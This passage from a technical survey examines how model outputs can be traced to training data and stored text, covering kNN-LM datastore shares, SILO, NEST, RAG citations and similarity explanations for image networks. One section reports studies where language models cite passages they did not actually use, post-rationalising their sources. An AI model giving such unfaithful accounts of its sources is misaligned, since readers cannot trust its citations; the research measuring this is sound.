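where $r$ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label, coded as 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Two examples with the same label have errors of the same sign in every class, so the first factor can't be negative. With different labels it can be. The label is thus part of the score, which helps it to find an example with that label. Used alone in a deep network, this factor did no better than chance at finding the original class, so the rest of the gradient is doing real work there.

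Hanawa and colleagues describe the first test as a minimal test of faithfulness and the other two as tests of plausibility, meaning whether a user would find the example convincing. None of the three compares the ranking with the effects of removing examples. Provenance Networks' index would pass the first test easily, since randomising the index branch would change the examples it returns.

More direct evidence is mixed at best. Like Koh and Liang in their work on images of 7s, Yeh and colleagues found that similarity did not separate helpful training images from harmful ones. For one query, they ranked CIFAR-10 images by Euclidean distance, representer values and influence functions, and only the last two mostly agreed on which images helped. Dai and Gifford's test is the strongest because they removed each generated picture's closest training image, and the resemblance persisted more often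 as the training set grew. In that setting, similarity was a poor guide to what the output depended on. For classifiers, researchers could settle the question by comparing the linear datamodeling scores of a nearest-neighbour ranking and an influence estimate on the same retrained models.

### Similar text for a language model's output

Developers of large language models have a practical reason to settle for similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model designed to be interpretable. It can link a passage of its output to words in the prompt, to named concepts and to training text. The link to concepts is exact because the model's last layer adds up one term for each concept plus a remainder. The link to training text comes from a search for similar passages.

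The search covers about 11 billion chunks of text, which a separate embedding model has turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. To look up a passage of output, the system runs it through Steerling-8B, averages the hidden vectors, and uses a small network to translate the average into the embedding model's space. It then returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the result. Compression reduces each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes.

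Madsen and colleagues say that these scores don't come from the model's own computation and don't estimate the effect of removing a training example. Influence functions would need an inverse Hessian, which they consider intractable for a model of this size. They call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They tested the search by looking up 1,000 chunks that were already in the index, and it returned the right chunk among the top ten 96.8% of the time. This test measures how much accuracy the index loses through compression, but it doesn't check the translation from Steerling-8B's vectors or whether the chunks influenced an output.

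The translation step makes the method less specific to the model than it appears. Madsen and colleagues train the small network to produce the vector that the embedding model would give the same passage. If it did this perfectly, Steerling-8B's hidden vectors would add nothing, and the search would depend only on the words of the output. Two language models that wrote the same sentence would then get the same list of sources, even if only one had trained on those sources. The list could still help a reader check a factual statement against similar text, but a publisher couldn't use it to show that the model had learned the statement from the publisher's pages.

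## What can be traced in language models that look up stored text?

Some language models search stored text while making a prediction instead of afterwards. The kNN-LM, for example, adds a nearest-neighbour lookup to an ordinary model. Every entry the lookup retrieves has an exact share of the prediction, and deleting a stored entry can change what the model writes.

Khandelwal and colleagues build the datastore by running a trained language model once over a collection of text. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets one entry, whose key is a vector the model computes from the preceding text and whose value is the token itself. A datastore made from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, therefore has 103 million entries. The method relies on the model giving similar vectors to contexts with similar continuations, such as "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of".

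For each prediction, the model encodes the text so far as a query $q$ and finds the set $N$ of the 1,024 nearest keys. The neighbours' probability for a token $y$ is the total read weight of the entries that store it:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)=\sum_{i\in N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[v_i=y], \qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\|q-k_i\|^2}}{\sum_{j\in N}e^{-\|q-k_j\|^2}} .$$

This is the weighted vote described in the earlier sections, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. The final probability is $\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$, where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary model's prediction.

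### The share of one stored token

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the neighbours give a word a probability of 0.70 while the ordinary model gives it 0.60. The datastore contributes $0.25\times0.70=0.175$ and the model contributes $0.75\times0.60=0.45$, so the final probability is 0.625.

An entry's share is $\lambda w_i$ if it stores the word and zero if it doesn't. The five read weights in the earlier example were 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.075 and 0.025. If only e1 and e2 store the word, e1's share is 0.10 and e2's is 0.075, which add up to the datastore's 0.175.

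Deleting e1, with no other entry replacing it, lowers the neighbours' probability to 0.50 and the final probability from 0.625 to 0.575, a deletion effect of 0.05. Switching off the lookup would leave the ordinary model's probability of 0.60. The datastore as a whole therefore supplied 0.175 of the final probability but raised it by only 0.025, because the ordinary model already gave the word a high probability. A publisher who wanted to know how much its text had improved the prediction would need the 0.025 figure.

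In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team's tour ends with "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The ordinary model gave this word a probability of 0.124 and the neighbours gave it 0.998. Almost all of the 0.998 came from one entry, taken from a sentence about the lasting impact of the team's captain. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the final probability would be 0.343, of which this entry would supply 0.250. In another example, from a description of a mushroom, the four nearest entries had weights between 0.018 and 0.031 and stored four different words. Each entry's share is just as exact in this example, but no short list of entries explains the prediction.

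Papers differ in which part $\lambda$ multiplies. Khandelwal and colleagues apply it to the neighbours. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) and *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) apply it to the ordinary model. Applying the example's 0.25 to the wrong part would change the probability to 0.675 and the datastore's contribution to 0.525.

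The shares also measure only the lookup's contribution. If the datastore holds the model's own training text, as it does in the WikiText-103 experiments, the same sentence also helped set the weights that produced the other 0.45.

### Stored text in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a widely used alternative. It finds relevant passages and inserts them into the prompt, where they pass through every layer together with the question, so no term in the output belongs to any one passage. Min and colleagues describe the two methods as influencing the output directly and indirectly, but they credit both with built-in attribution. Li and colleagues argue that retrieval into the prompt doesn't guarantee faithful attribution. This seems right, because a record of the prompt shows which passages could have influenced the output, but not how much each one did, if at all.

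The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* by Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) treats tracing to training data and tracing to text supplied with the question as separate problems. It defines both by how much the probability of the output changes when the source changes. The same article can be a source in both senses. If the model learned a fact from the article in training, adding the article to the prompt may not change that probability.

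The direct way to measure a passage's effect is to delete it, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and recompute the probability of the original answer. Suppose two passages state the same date, and the model gives that date a probability of 0.90 when the prompt contains either or both passages and 0.30 when it contains neither. Deleting one passage has no effect, but deleting both lowers the probability by 0.60. The remaining 0.30 comes from the question and the model's weights.

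Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) score many pieces of text at once by splitting the context into sentences and fitting a linear model that gives each sentence a score. The method works like a linear datamodel, except that each observation requires running the model once instead of training it again. It also has the same weakness, since a linear model fitted to the four probabilities in the example would give each passage a score of 0.30 and predict a probability of 1.05 with both passages present.

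A sentence can be too coarse a unit if it holds several facts. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each token of the context for its contribution to one token of the answer. It turns the context into a small kNN-LM datastore and takes a distance-weighted vote among the entries nearest to the answer's token. A subset of entries scores 1 if its votes for that token weigh at least as much as its votes for all other tokens, and 0 otherwise. The method computes each entry's Shapley value for this score with Wang, Mittal and Jia's algorithm for weighted votes. On two benchmarks, it improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11–23%.

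The values are exact for the vote, but the language model did not use that vote to write its answer. It used the whole prompt, and could have taken a year from one sentence while the vote gave more weight to another sentence with the same year. TokenShapley also does not test whether the answer changes when text is removed from the model's prompt. It can therefore help a reader find where the context states a fact, but it does not show whether the model used that statement.

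### Citations that support an answer without producing it

Many systems prompt the model itself to cite a passage for each sentence it writes. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the passage supports the sentence, from faithful ones, where the model used the passage. A model may produce an answer without using the passages and then find one that fits, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. Checking the citation won't reveal this, because the passage does support the answer.

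The paper tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters designed to cite sources in its answers, by inserting the model's own statements into random documents. The model cited those documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. They copy four consecutive words from a sentence of the answer, append them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite, and run the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article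 was still in the prompt.

On three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences, and on a fourth set, which uses web text, it moved for 3%. Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. In the main test that rate is zero, because they choose a passage that the model left uncited for that sentence and the model's output is repeatable. In a variant that alters passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the added words.

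The result shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but it is weaker evidence that the original citation was unfaithful. The added words name Ledger, so the model may have used them on the second run. The test also misses unfaithful citations that do not change. If the model had learned from training who played the Joker, it could cite the article both times without using it. Deleting the article and recomputing the answer's probability would test directly whether the answer depends on the article.

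Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rate of moved citations as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement. This is unsurprising, since a reward for the right answer is the same whichever passage the agent cites.

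### Keeping the text out of the weights

SILO makes tracing easier by separating the text that trains the weights from the text in the datastore. Min and colleagues collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, and trained their main 1.3-billion-parameter model on the public-domain text and permissively licensed software. Copyrighted books, news, private emails and similar text go only into the datastore. Because the weights were never trained on this text, deleting an entry from the datastore has the same effect on the output as retraining the model without it.

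The comparison model is Pythia, which is about the same size but trained mostly on text with restrictive or unclear licences. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens would score 20.

| Text | SILO without a datastore | With retrieval into the prompt | With kNN lookup | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
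| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the lookup closes about 90% of the gap between SILO and Pythia. Most of this comes from large gains on news, clinical notes and emails, where SILO outperforms Pythia. On copyrighted books, which are central to the legal dispute, it closes only 28% of the gap. The comparison also favours SILO because, for each kind of text, SILO had a datastore of up to a billion tokens of that same kind, while Pythia had no datastore. Pythia also improves when it is given one.

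Min and colleagues swapped parts of the two models and found that most of the remaining gap between them came from SILO's ordinary predictions. SILO's encoder, which finds the neighbours, worked fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of text. This helps to explain why the lookup did better than retrieval into the prompt, which relies entirely on the weaker ordinary predictions.

Min and colleagues illustrate attribution by showing the nearest entry for some predictions. In a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel, the word after "a mass breakout from" is "Azkaban", the wizards' prison. The nearest entry comes from the fourth novel, where a character describes the order "to be sent to Azkaban". The source is easy to check, but it concerns a different event, so it supplied the word and not the fact that a breakout had happened. The example also doesn't give the entry's read weight, so a reader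 can't tell how much the entry contributed to the prediction.

One test of removal measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, always leaving that novel out of the datastore. The average was 17.4 with no datastore, 12.9 with a datastore of books that included the other six novels, and 16.5 with a datastore of the same size that included none. The six novels account for 3.6 of the 4.5 points of improvement. This result shows the effect of deleting a large group of entries, but provides little evidence about the effect of single sentences.

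Min and colleagues also say that removing text from the datastore guarantees that it no longer contributes to any prediction. This is true of the lookup, since a search can't return an entry that isn't there. But they make the claim for all models of this kind, and it is false for a kNN-LM whose datastore is its own training text, because training on that text also changed the model's weights, and removing the entry doesn't reverse those changes.

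SILO's guarantee depends on how well its developers sorted the text. They relied on stated licences and warn that the sorting is imperfect. A court ruling in the public domain could quote a protected article, and training on the ruling would then let the quotation influence the weights. Copies are also a problem in the datastore, because removing a novel doesn't remove passages quoted in a review.

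The search index can also keep a faint trace of a deleted entry. To speed up the search, Khandelwal and colleagues group the keys around 4,096 centres, which they place using a random sample of a million keys. Deleting an entry later doesn't move a centre that it helped to place. The effect is probably tiny, but only rebuilding the index would guarantee its removal.

The guarantee covers influence, but the model can still reproduce a protected text while it is in the datastore. Min and colleagues say that operators may still need permission to use the text.

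### Copying a passage together with its source

In NEST, Li and colleagues' system, the model uses source text as it writes. NEST first retrieves 40 passages for the question, then builds a small token datastore from those passages alone. This avoids storing a vector for every token of Wikipedia and filters out similar-looking entries from irrelevant articles.

Instead of a fixed $\lambda$, NEST computes the ordinary model's weight at each step from the distances to the nearest and farthest of the retrieved entries:

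$$\lambda_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{d_{\min}/d_{\max}-\alpha}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are settings. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, for example, a ratio of 0.2 gives the ordinary model a weight of 0.05, so the retrieved text dominates. A ratio of 0.8, where no entry stands out, gives the model a weight of 0.95. An entry's share is now $(1-\lambda_t)w_i$, so the same read weight can produce a large share at one word and a negligible one at the next.

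When the retrieved text has enough weight, NEST doesn't stop at one word. It takes the highest-weighted entry that stores the chosen word and proposes the words that follow it in the source. The mixture of the two predictions then checks the proposal word by word. It accepts a word $w$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p(w)}{\gamma\,\max_u p(u)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a leniency setting. If a proposed word has a probability of 0.2, the likeliest word has 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, NEST accepts the proposed word 80% of the time. At the first rejection it drops the rest of the span and chooses a new word from the mixture.

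NEST made the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat generate text 1.8 times as fast, because it often accepts several words at once. It also raised the model's score for factual accuracy in biographies by 21.6%, although adding retrieved text to the prompt generally did better on that task. NEST beat an ordinary kNN-LM on most tasks.

A copied span has a known source because NEST took the words from that document. This makes the attribution more reliable than a citation that a model adds afterwards, but it doesn't show that the document was necessary for the answer. Several entries may have stored the first word, and NEST identifies only the one with the highest weight. The ordinary model may also have been likely to write the same words without the document. In the earlier example, NEST would credit e1 for a word to which e2 and the ordinary model also contributed.

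### Do the gains come from the stored facts?

Khandelwal and colleagues thought the lookup helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Their examples support this, but they deliberately chose cases where the neighbours did much better than the ordinary model.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, examined a datastore that holds only text the model has already trained on. The lookup still lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10. One difference between the lookup and the model's ordinary output is that the lookup uses a vector from slightly earlier in the network's last layer. Xu and colleagues removed the datastore and trained an extra output layer on that earlier vector, with one learned vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Mixing this layer's predictions with the ordinary ones lowered perplexity to 20.35, a little over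 half of the improvement that the datastore gave.

Approximate search also improved perplexity, which was 19.17 with the usual fast search and 19.74 with the true nearest neighbours and exact distances. Xu and colleagues suspect that the search errors keep the lookup from fitting its stored text too closely. Because the distances can be slightly wrong, the read weights are a less reliable guide to which stored context was most similar, though they are still the weights that the model used.

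The entries do matter for the rest of the gain. Perplexity kept falling almost in proportion as the datastore grew from 5% to 100% of its full size, and adding more learned vectors per token didn't close the gap. Simple memorisation doesn't explain it either, since mixing in a second model that had overfitted the training text gave no improvement. SILO's Harry Potter test is also evidence that particular text matters when the model wasn't trained on it. A share therefore correctly shows where the probability came from, but a layer with no entries might have supplied part of it equally well.

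In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about rare words. They gave GPT-2 XL, which had not been trained on Wikipedia, a datastore made from WikiText-103 and rearranged the data so that the test articles contained many rare tokens. Overall perplexity improved from 17.30 to 15.68. But when the correct token appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave it a lower average probability than GPT-2 XL alone did.

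| Token | Times in the datastore | Average from neighbours | Average from the model | Mixture with λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 0.247 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.236 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.447 |

The main reason is that the search often misses rare tokens. When the correct token had fewer than ten entries, it was absent from all 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. The keys for rare tokens are scattered among entries for other tokens, and compression distorts them more. So the datastore may contribute nothing to the prediction of a rare name, which is the kind of output a user might most want to trace.

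Even if the neighbours give rare tokens a lower average probability than the model does, mixing them in can improve perplexity on those tokens. Suppose a rare token comes up twice. The model gives it probabilities of 0.8 and then 0.001, while the neighbours give it 0 and then 0.5. The neighbours' average is lower (0.25 against 0.40), but mixing them in reduces perplexity over the two occurrences from 35.4 to 3.6, because it greatly raises the probability of the second, which the model had put near zero. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that average probability and perplexity can differ. A lookup that usually fails on rare words but occasionally finds the one relevant sentence would fit both their results and Khandelwal and colleagues' examples.

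In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) found a clearer benefit for rare words in a test of grammar, where the model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For relative clauses, the lookup raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0.41 to 0.70 with rare words and from 0.89 to 0.95 with frequent words. The gap between rare and frequent words narrowed in all three constructions they tested but didn't close in any.

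In that test, the stored sentences helped mainly through their structure. Searching by word meaning alone gave little benefit and often lowered accuracy. Randomly chosen neighbours with the right structure helped more on rare-word sentences than the most similar neighbours without it. An entry can therefore contribute because its sentence is built like the query, even if its subject is unrelated to the answer. A reader who checks the entry for a supporting fact may wrongly conclude that the lookup found nothing useful.

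### From datastores back to weights

In 2026 the kNN-LM is more a basis for other methods than a system in general use. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as an example of explicit memory, because the values it stores are words from real text, kept outside the network. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses the lookup to help detect machine-written text, and notes that kNN-LMs do well on tasks with recurring patterns but help less with multi-step reasoning.

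The datastore's size is a serious obstacle. According to *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026), an uncompressed entry with a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,196 bytes. At that rate, the 207 billion tokens of the Pile, a standard training collection, would fill about 1.7 petabytes. Several groups now use the datastore only during training, then replace it with a network that imitates its answers.

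The largest such system is in *Memory Decoder at Scale* by Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026). They computed the neighbours' predictions throughout the Pile and trained memory networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters to reproduce them. At prediction time, the memory network's output replaces $p_{\text{kNN}}$ in the usual mixture. Adding the largest memory to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same score as a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

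The mixture still shows how much of a word's probability the memory network supplied, but that part can no longer be divided among the stored entries. Deleting a document from the original datastore has no effect on the finished system. The training data don't show which sentences contributed either, because Wei and colleagues save space by adding up the weights of all neighbours that store the same token and keeping only the totals.

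Han and colleagues do without the datastore. In their system, ResMem, a language model is given retrieved passages during training, and a memory network learns a correction that brings the model's predictions without the passages closer to its predictions with them. This cut the storage needed to prepare the training data from 602 to 32 gibibytes on a small part of Wikipedia. Average F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 32.8% to 34.5% on five sets of questions. ResMem adds its correction to the model's scores before the softmax, so even the memory's total contribution isn't a simple share of the probability. For both systems, tracing an output to a document again requires an estimate of how training on that document changed the weights.

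## Why does the network treat a stored example as similar to the query?

An exact share shows which stored example the network used and how much it counted, but not which of the example's features made it similar to the query. A read weight of 0.40 could come from the shape of an animal, the colour of the ground or a logo in the corner.

Suppose a memory holds photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. Four features describe each photograph (cow, camel, grass and sand), coded 1 if present and 0 if not. The model compares encoded photographs by dot product. Encoder X multiplies only the animal features by 3, and encoder Y multiplies only the background features by 3.

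| Query | Stored photograph | Similarity with X | Similarity with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow on grass | 10 | 10 |
| Cow on grass | Camel on sand | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | Cow on grass | 9 | 1 |
| Cow on sand | Camel on sand | 1 | 9 |

For the cow on grass, the two encoders produce the same neighbours, read weights, shares and deletion effects, so these results fit both "the model recognised a cow" and "the model recognised a field". The two explanations imply different labels only for an unusual combination such as a cow on sand, which a vote using encoder Y would label a camel.

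### Splitting a similarity into pairs of features

For a linear encoder, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$, a little algebra tells the accounts apart. The similarity between a query $x$ and a stored example $x'$ is

$$\langle Wx, Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_i,W_{i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'},$$

where $W_i$ is the column of $W$ for feature $i$. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from each input. For two cows on grass, encoder X gets 9 from the cow–cow pair and 1 from the grass–grass pair, and encoder Y gets the opposite.

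The split has to use pairs because an encoder can match unlike features. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, 1 for a cow plus 2 for grass. Two photographs of cows on grass both get 3, so their similarity is 9:

| | Cow in neighbour | Grass in neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in query | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grass in query | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Nearly half the similarity comes from matching a cow in one photograph with grass in the other. Separate heatmaps on the query and the neighbour show only each region's total contribution. They would look the same if the cow–cow pair contributed 3, the grass–grass pair 6 and the mixed pairs nothing. Memory Wrap's pixel highlights on the query and the memory images have this limitation.

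Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extend the split to deep encoders with a method called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does the same for pairs of neurons. If $R_{kk'}$ is the part of the similarity assigned to neuron $k$ for the query and $k'$ for the neighbour, then a pair in the layer below receives

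$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{j,j'}a_j a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{jk})\,\rho(w_{j'k'})}\,R_{kk'} .$$

Here $a$ is a neuron's activation, $w$ is a connection weight, and $\rho$ gives positive weights slightly more emphasis. In a network of standard rectifier layers without bias terms, the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity. Tracking every pair would take far too much memory, but an equivalent calculation runs ordinary LRP on each image, once for every number in the encoded vector, and multiplies the results together.

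Nobody knows the true reasons behind a deep network's similarity scores, so Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a small network they had trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP's scores were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, a standard image network. In one pair of photographs, each showing a large animal, the similarity came mostly from a small white calf at the side of the first photograph. In another pair, the network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head.

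The best evidence that these explanations are informative comes from photographs of faces. BiLRP attributed similarity in the network's last feature layer to little more than the eyes or nose, and similarity in a middle layer to more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart. They trained a separate classifier on each layer to recognise 605 people, and accuracy was 62% with the middle layer and 19% with the last. These results are independent evidence because the classifiers did not use BiLRP.

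Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive a similar split that works for any differentiable pair of encoders. It needs an uninformative reference for each input, such as a black image. For inputs $a$ and $b$ with references $r_a$ and $r_b$, the score for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j .$$

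$J^a_{ki}$ is the average rate at which the $k$-th number in the encoded vector changes with feature $i$, along a straight line from the reference to the input. Apart from numerical error, the scores add up to

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b),$$

where $f$ is the similarity. The total therefore equals $f(a,b)$ only if the other three terms cancel or are close to zero, which a user can check by computing them. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), this method and BiLRP both multiply two matrices of sensitivities and differ in how they obtain them. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the newer method to predict what people look at.

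Explaining one similarity still doesn't explain a read weight, because a read weight depends on how an entry compares with the others. With a softmax over dot products, the ratio of two read weights is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_3}=e^{\,q\cdot k_1-q\cdot k_3}.$$

A feature that adds the same amount to the query's similarities to e1 and e3 cancels out when the two are compared. If every stored photograph shows grass, the pair scores for grass may be high even though grass has no effect on the vote. A user can find out why e1 outweighed e3 by splitting both similarities by feature and subtracting one set of contributions from the other.

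### Tracing a prediction to regions of training images

Pair scores describe how the trained encoder compares two images. A region of a training image can also affect the prediction by changing the weights during training. To find such regions, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) takes the cosine similarity between the gradients for a training image and a query, then computes how this score changes with each pixel of the training image.

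One demonstration of the method used a network that separates sheep from cows. Every training photograph of a sheep had a red square in one corner, and the test photographs had none. The network often mistook test sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep in a misclassified test photograph, which gave no hint of the problem. The heatmap on the most influential training image highlighted the red square. A heatmap on the query can't reveal this kind of cause, because it can't highlight something the query lacks.

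In a broader test on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George kept the 20% of a training image's pixels with the highest scores and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. One training step on the altered image lowered the loss on the query by 0.078, while a step on an image with a random 20% of its pixels raised it by 0.083. The images came from a held-out set and the network took only one extra step, although the paper calls this retraining. The result is therefore stronger evidence about which pixels would help if training continued than about what the network learned from each image it was originally trained on.

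### Comparing parts of images

Another approach is to design a network that compares parts of images, which narrows down the possible reasons for a match. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced for identifying birds, turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each describing one region. It compares them with learned vectors called prototypes, ten for each species. The score for prototype $p_j$ comes from the closest region $z$:

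$$s_j=\max_z\,\log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

The score for species $k$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_{kj}s_j$, to which prototype $j$ contributes exactly $w_{kj}s_j$. During training, one loss term pulls each photograph towards a prototype of its own species, and another keeps it away from the prototypes of other species. The training procedure then replaces each prototype with the nearest region vector from a training photograph of the same species, so each prototype is a stored piece of a training example.

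A photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored example of a head and 4.392 against a stored example of a wing. With the initial training weight of 1 for each, the two would add 10.891 to the score for that species. With two of the six bases tested, the network classified 200 species more accurately than an ordinary network with the same base. With the other four, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower.

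In the cow example, a head prototype and a grass prototype would have separate shares, so a user could see which mattered more. Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes represent background, and they remove prototypes whose nearest training regions come from a mixture of classes. But if only the cow photographs contain grass, the nearest regions to a grass prototype all come from the cow class, so the grass prototype would stay.

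Highlighting the matched parts doesn't fully explain why the network treats them as similar. A match between two wings could depend on their colour, shape or texture, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype. The region's vector may also depend on pixels outside the highlighted rectangle. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a benchmark that alters only those pixels and measures how far the prototype's score falls. A large fall means the rectangle doesn't show everything the network matched.

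### When the network's similarity differs from ours

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the network's measure of similarity matches the user's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether things the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

Researchers first looked for image regions that ProtoPNet scores as similar but that don't look similar to people. They added noise too faint to see to photographs of birds, choosing it so that a prototype would match the wrong place. In one photograph, a stored head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head. With a ResNet-18 base, they could move at least one of the top five prototypes in this way for 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs. This shows that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee visible likeness, but it is weak evidence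 about how often explanations fail in normal use, because ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead.

In the second, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. People can hardly see the difference. The ResNet-18 version correctly identified 80.2% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but 44.7% of the uncompressed originals. The network had evidently used the compression to recognise species, but its explanations still pointed to heads and wings.

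Each problem can be partly fixed. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the misleading noise from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training images, regardless of species, made the prototype scores steadier and kept accuracy on the original images at 76.3%, about the same as for a network trained on uncompressed photographs. This second fix works only for a cue that developers already suspect.

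*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) strengthens the objection. The researchers gave ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet, prototypes taken from photographs of cars. The best version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% using bird prototypes, although the smallest version dropped from 84.5% to 77.8%. One correct prediction rested mainly on the similarity between a bird's eye and a car's headlight. The result shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the pictures explain anything. It doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because the researchers had selected car parts whose vectors were close to those of the original prototypes. They also warn that people tend to find a resemblance between any two patches they see side by side.

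Several papers identify faults in prototypes or try to correct them. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that many prototypes repeat the same part, and obtained more varied ones by clustering features from large pretrained vision models. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes concepts, such as one that responded both to a red wing with a leg and to a leg alone. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) notes that prototypes learned without labelled concepts may capture recurring visual patterns that don't correspond to any human concept. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) collects measures of such faults, including how much prototypes rely on the background.

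*Engram Memory Network* (2026) presents a method meant to produce prototypes that look more like the query. On two automatic measures designed to agree with human judgements of likeness, it scored 17.06% better on average than the best earlier method. The pairs are therefore more convincing to look at, but the network can match two images for a different reason than the one that makes them look alike to us, as happened with the compressed photographs.

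### Stored examples that are close to everything

Some entries, called hubs, appear among the neighbours of a great many queries. A hub can have a large and exact share of a prediction even when it has little to do with the query.

Euclidean distance gives one reason why this happens. The negative squared distance between a query and a key is

$$-\|q-k\|^2=2\,q\cdot k-\|k\|^2-\|q\|^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every entry, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends only on the stored entry, so it gives a short key the same advantage for every query. This problem tends to grow with the number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes it to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces in general and warns that hubs can bring irrelevant text into retrieval systems.

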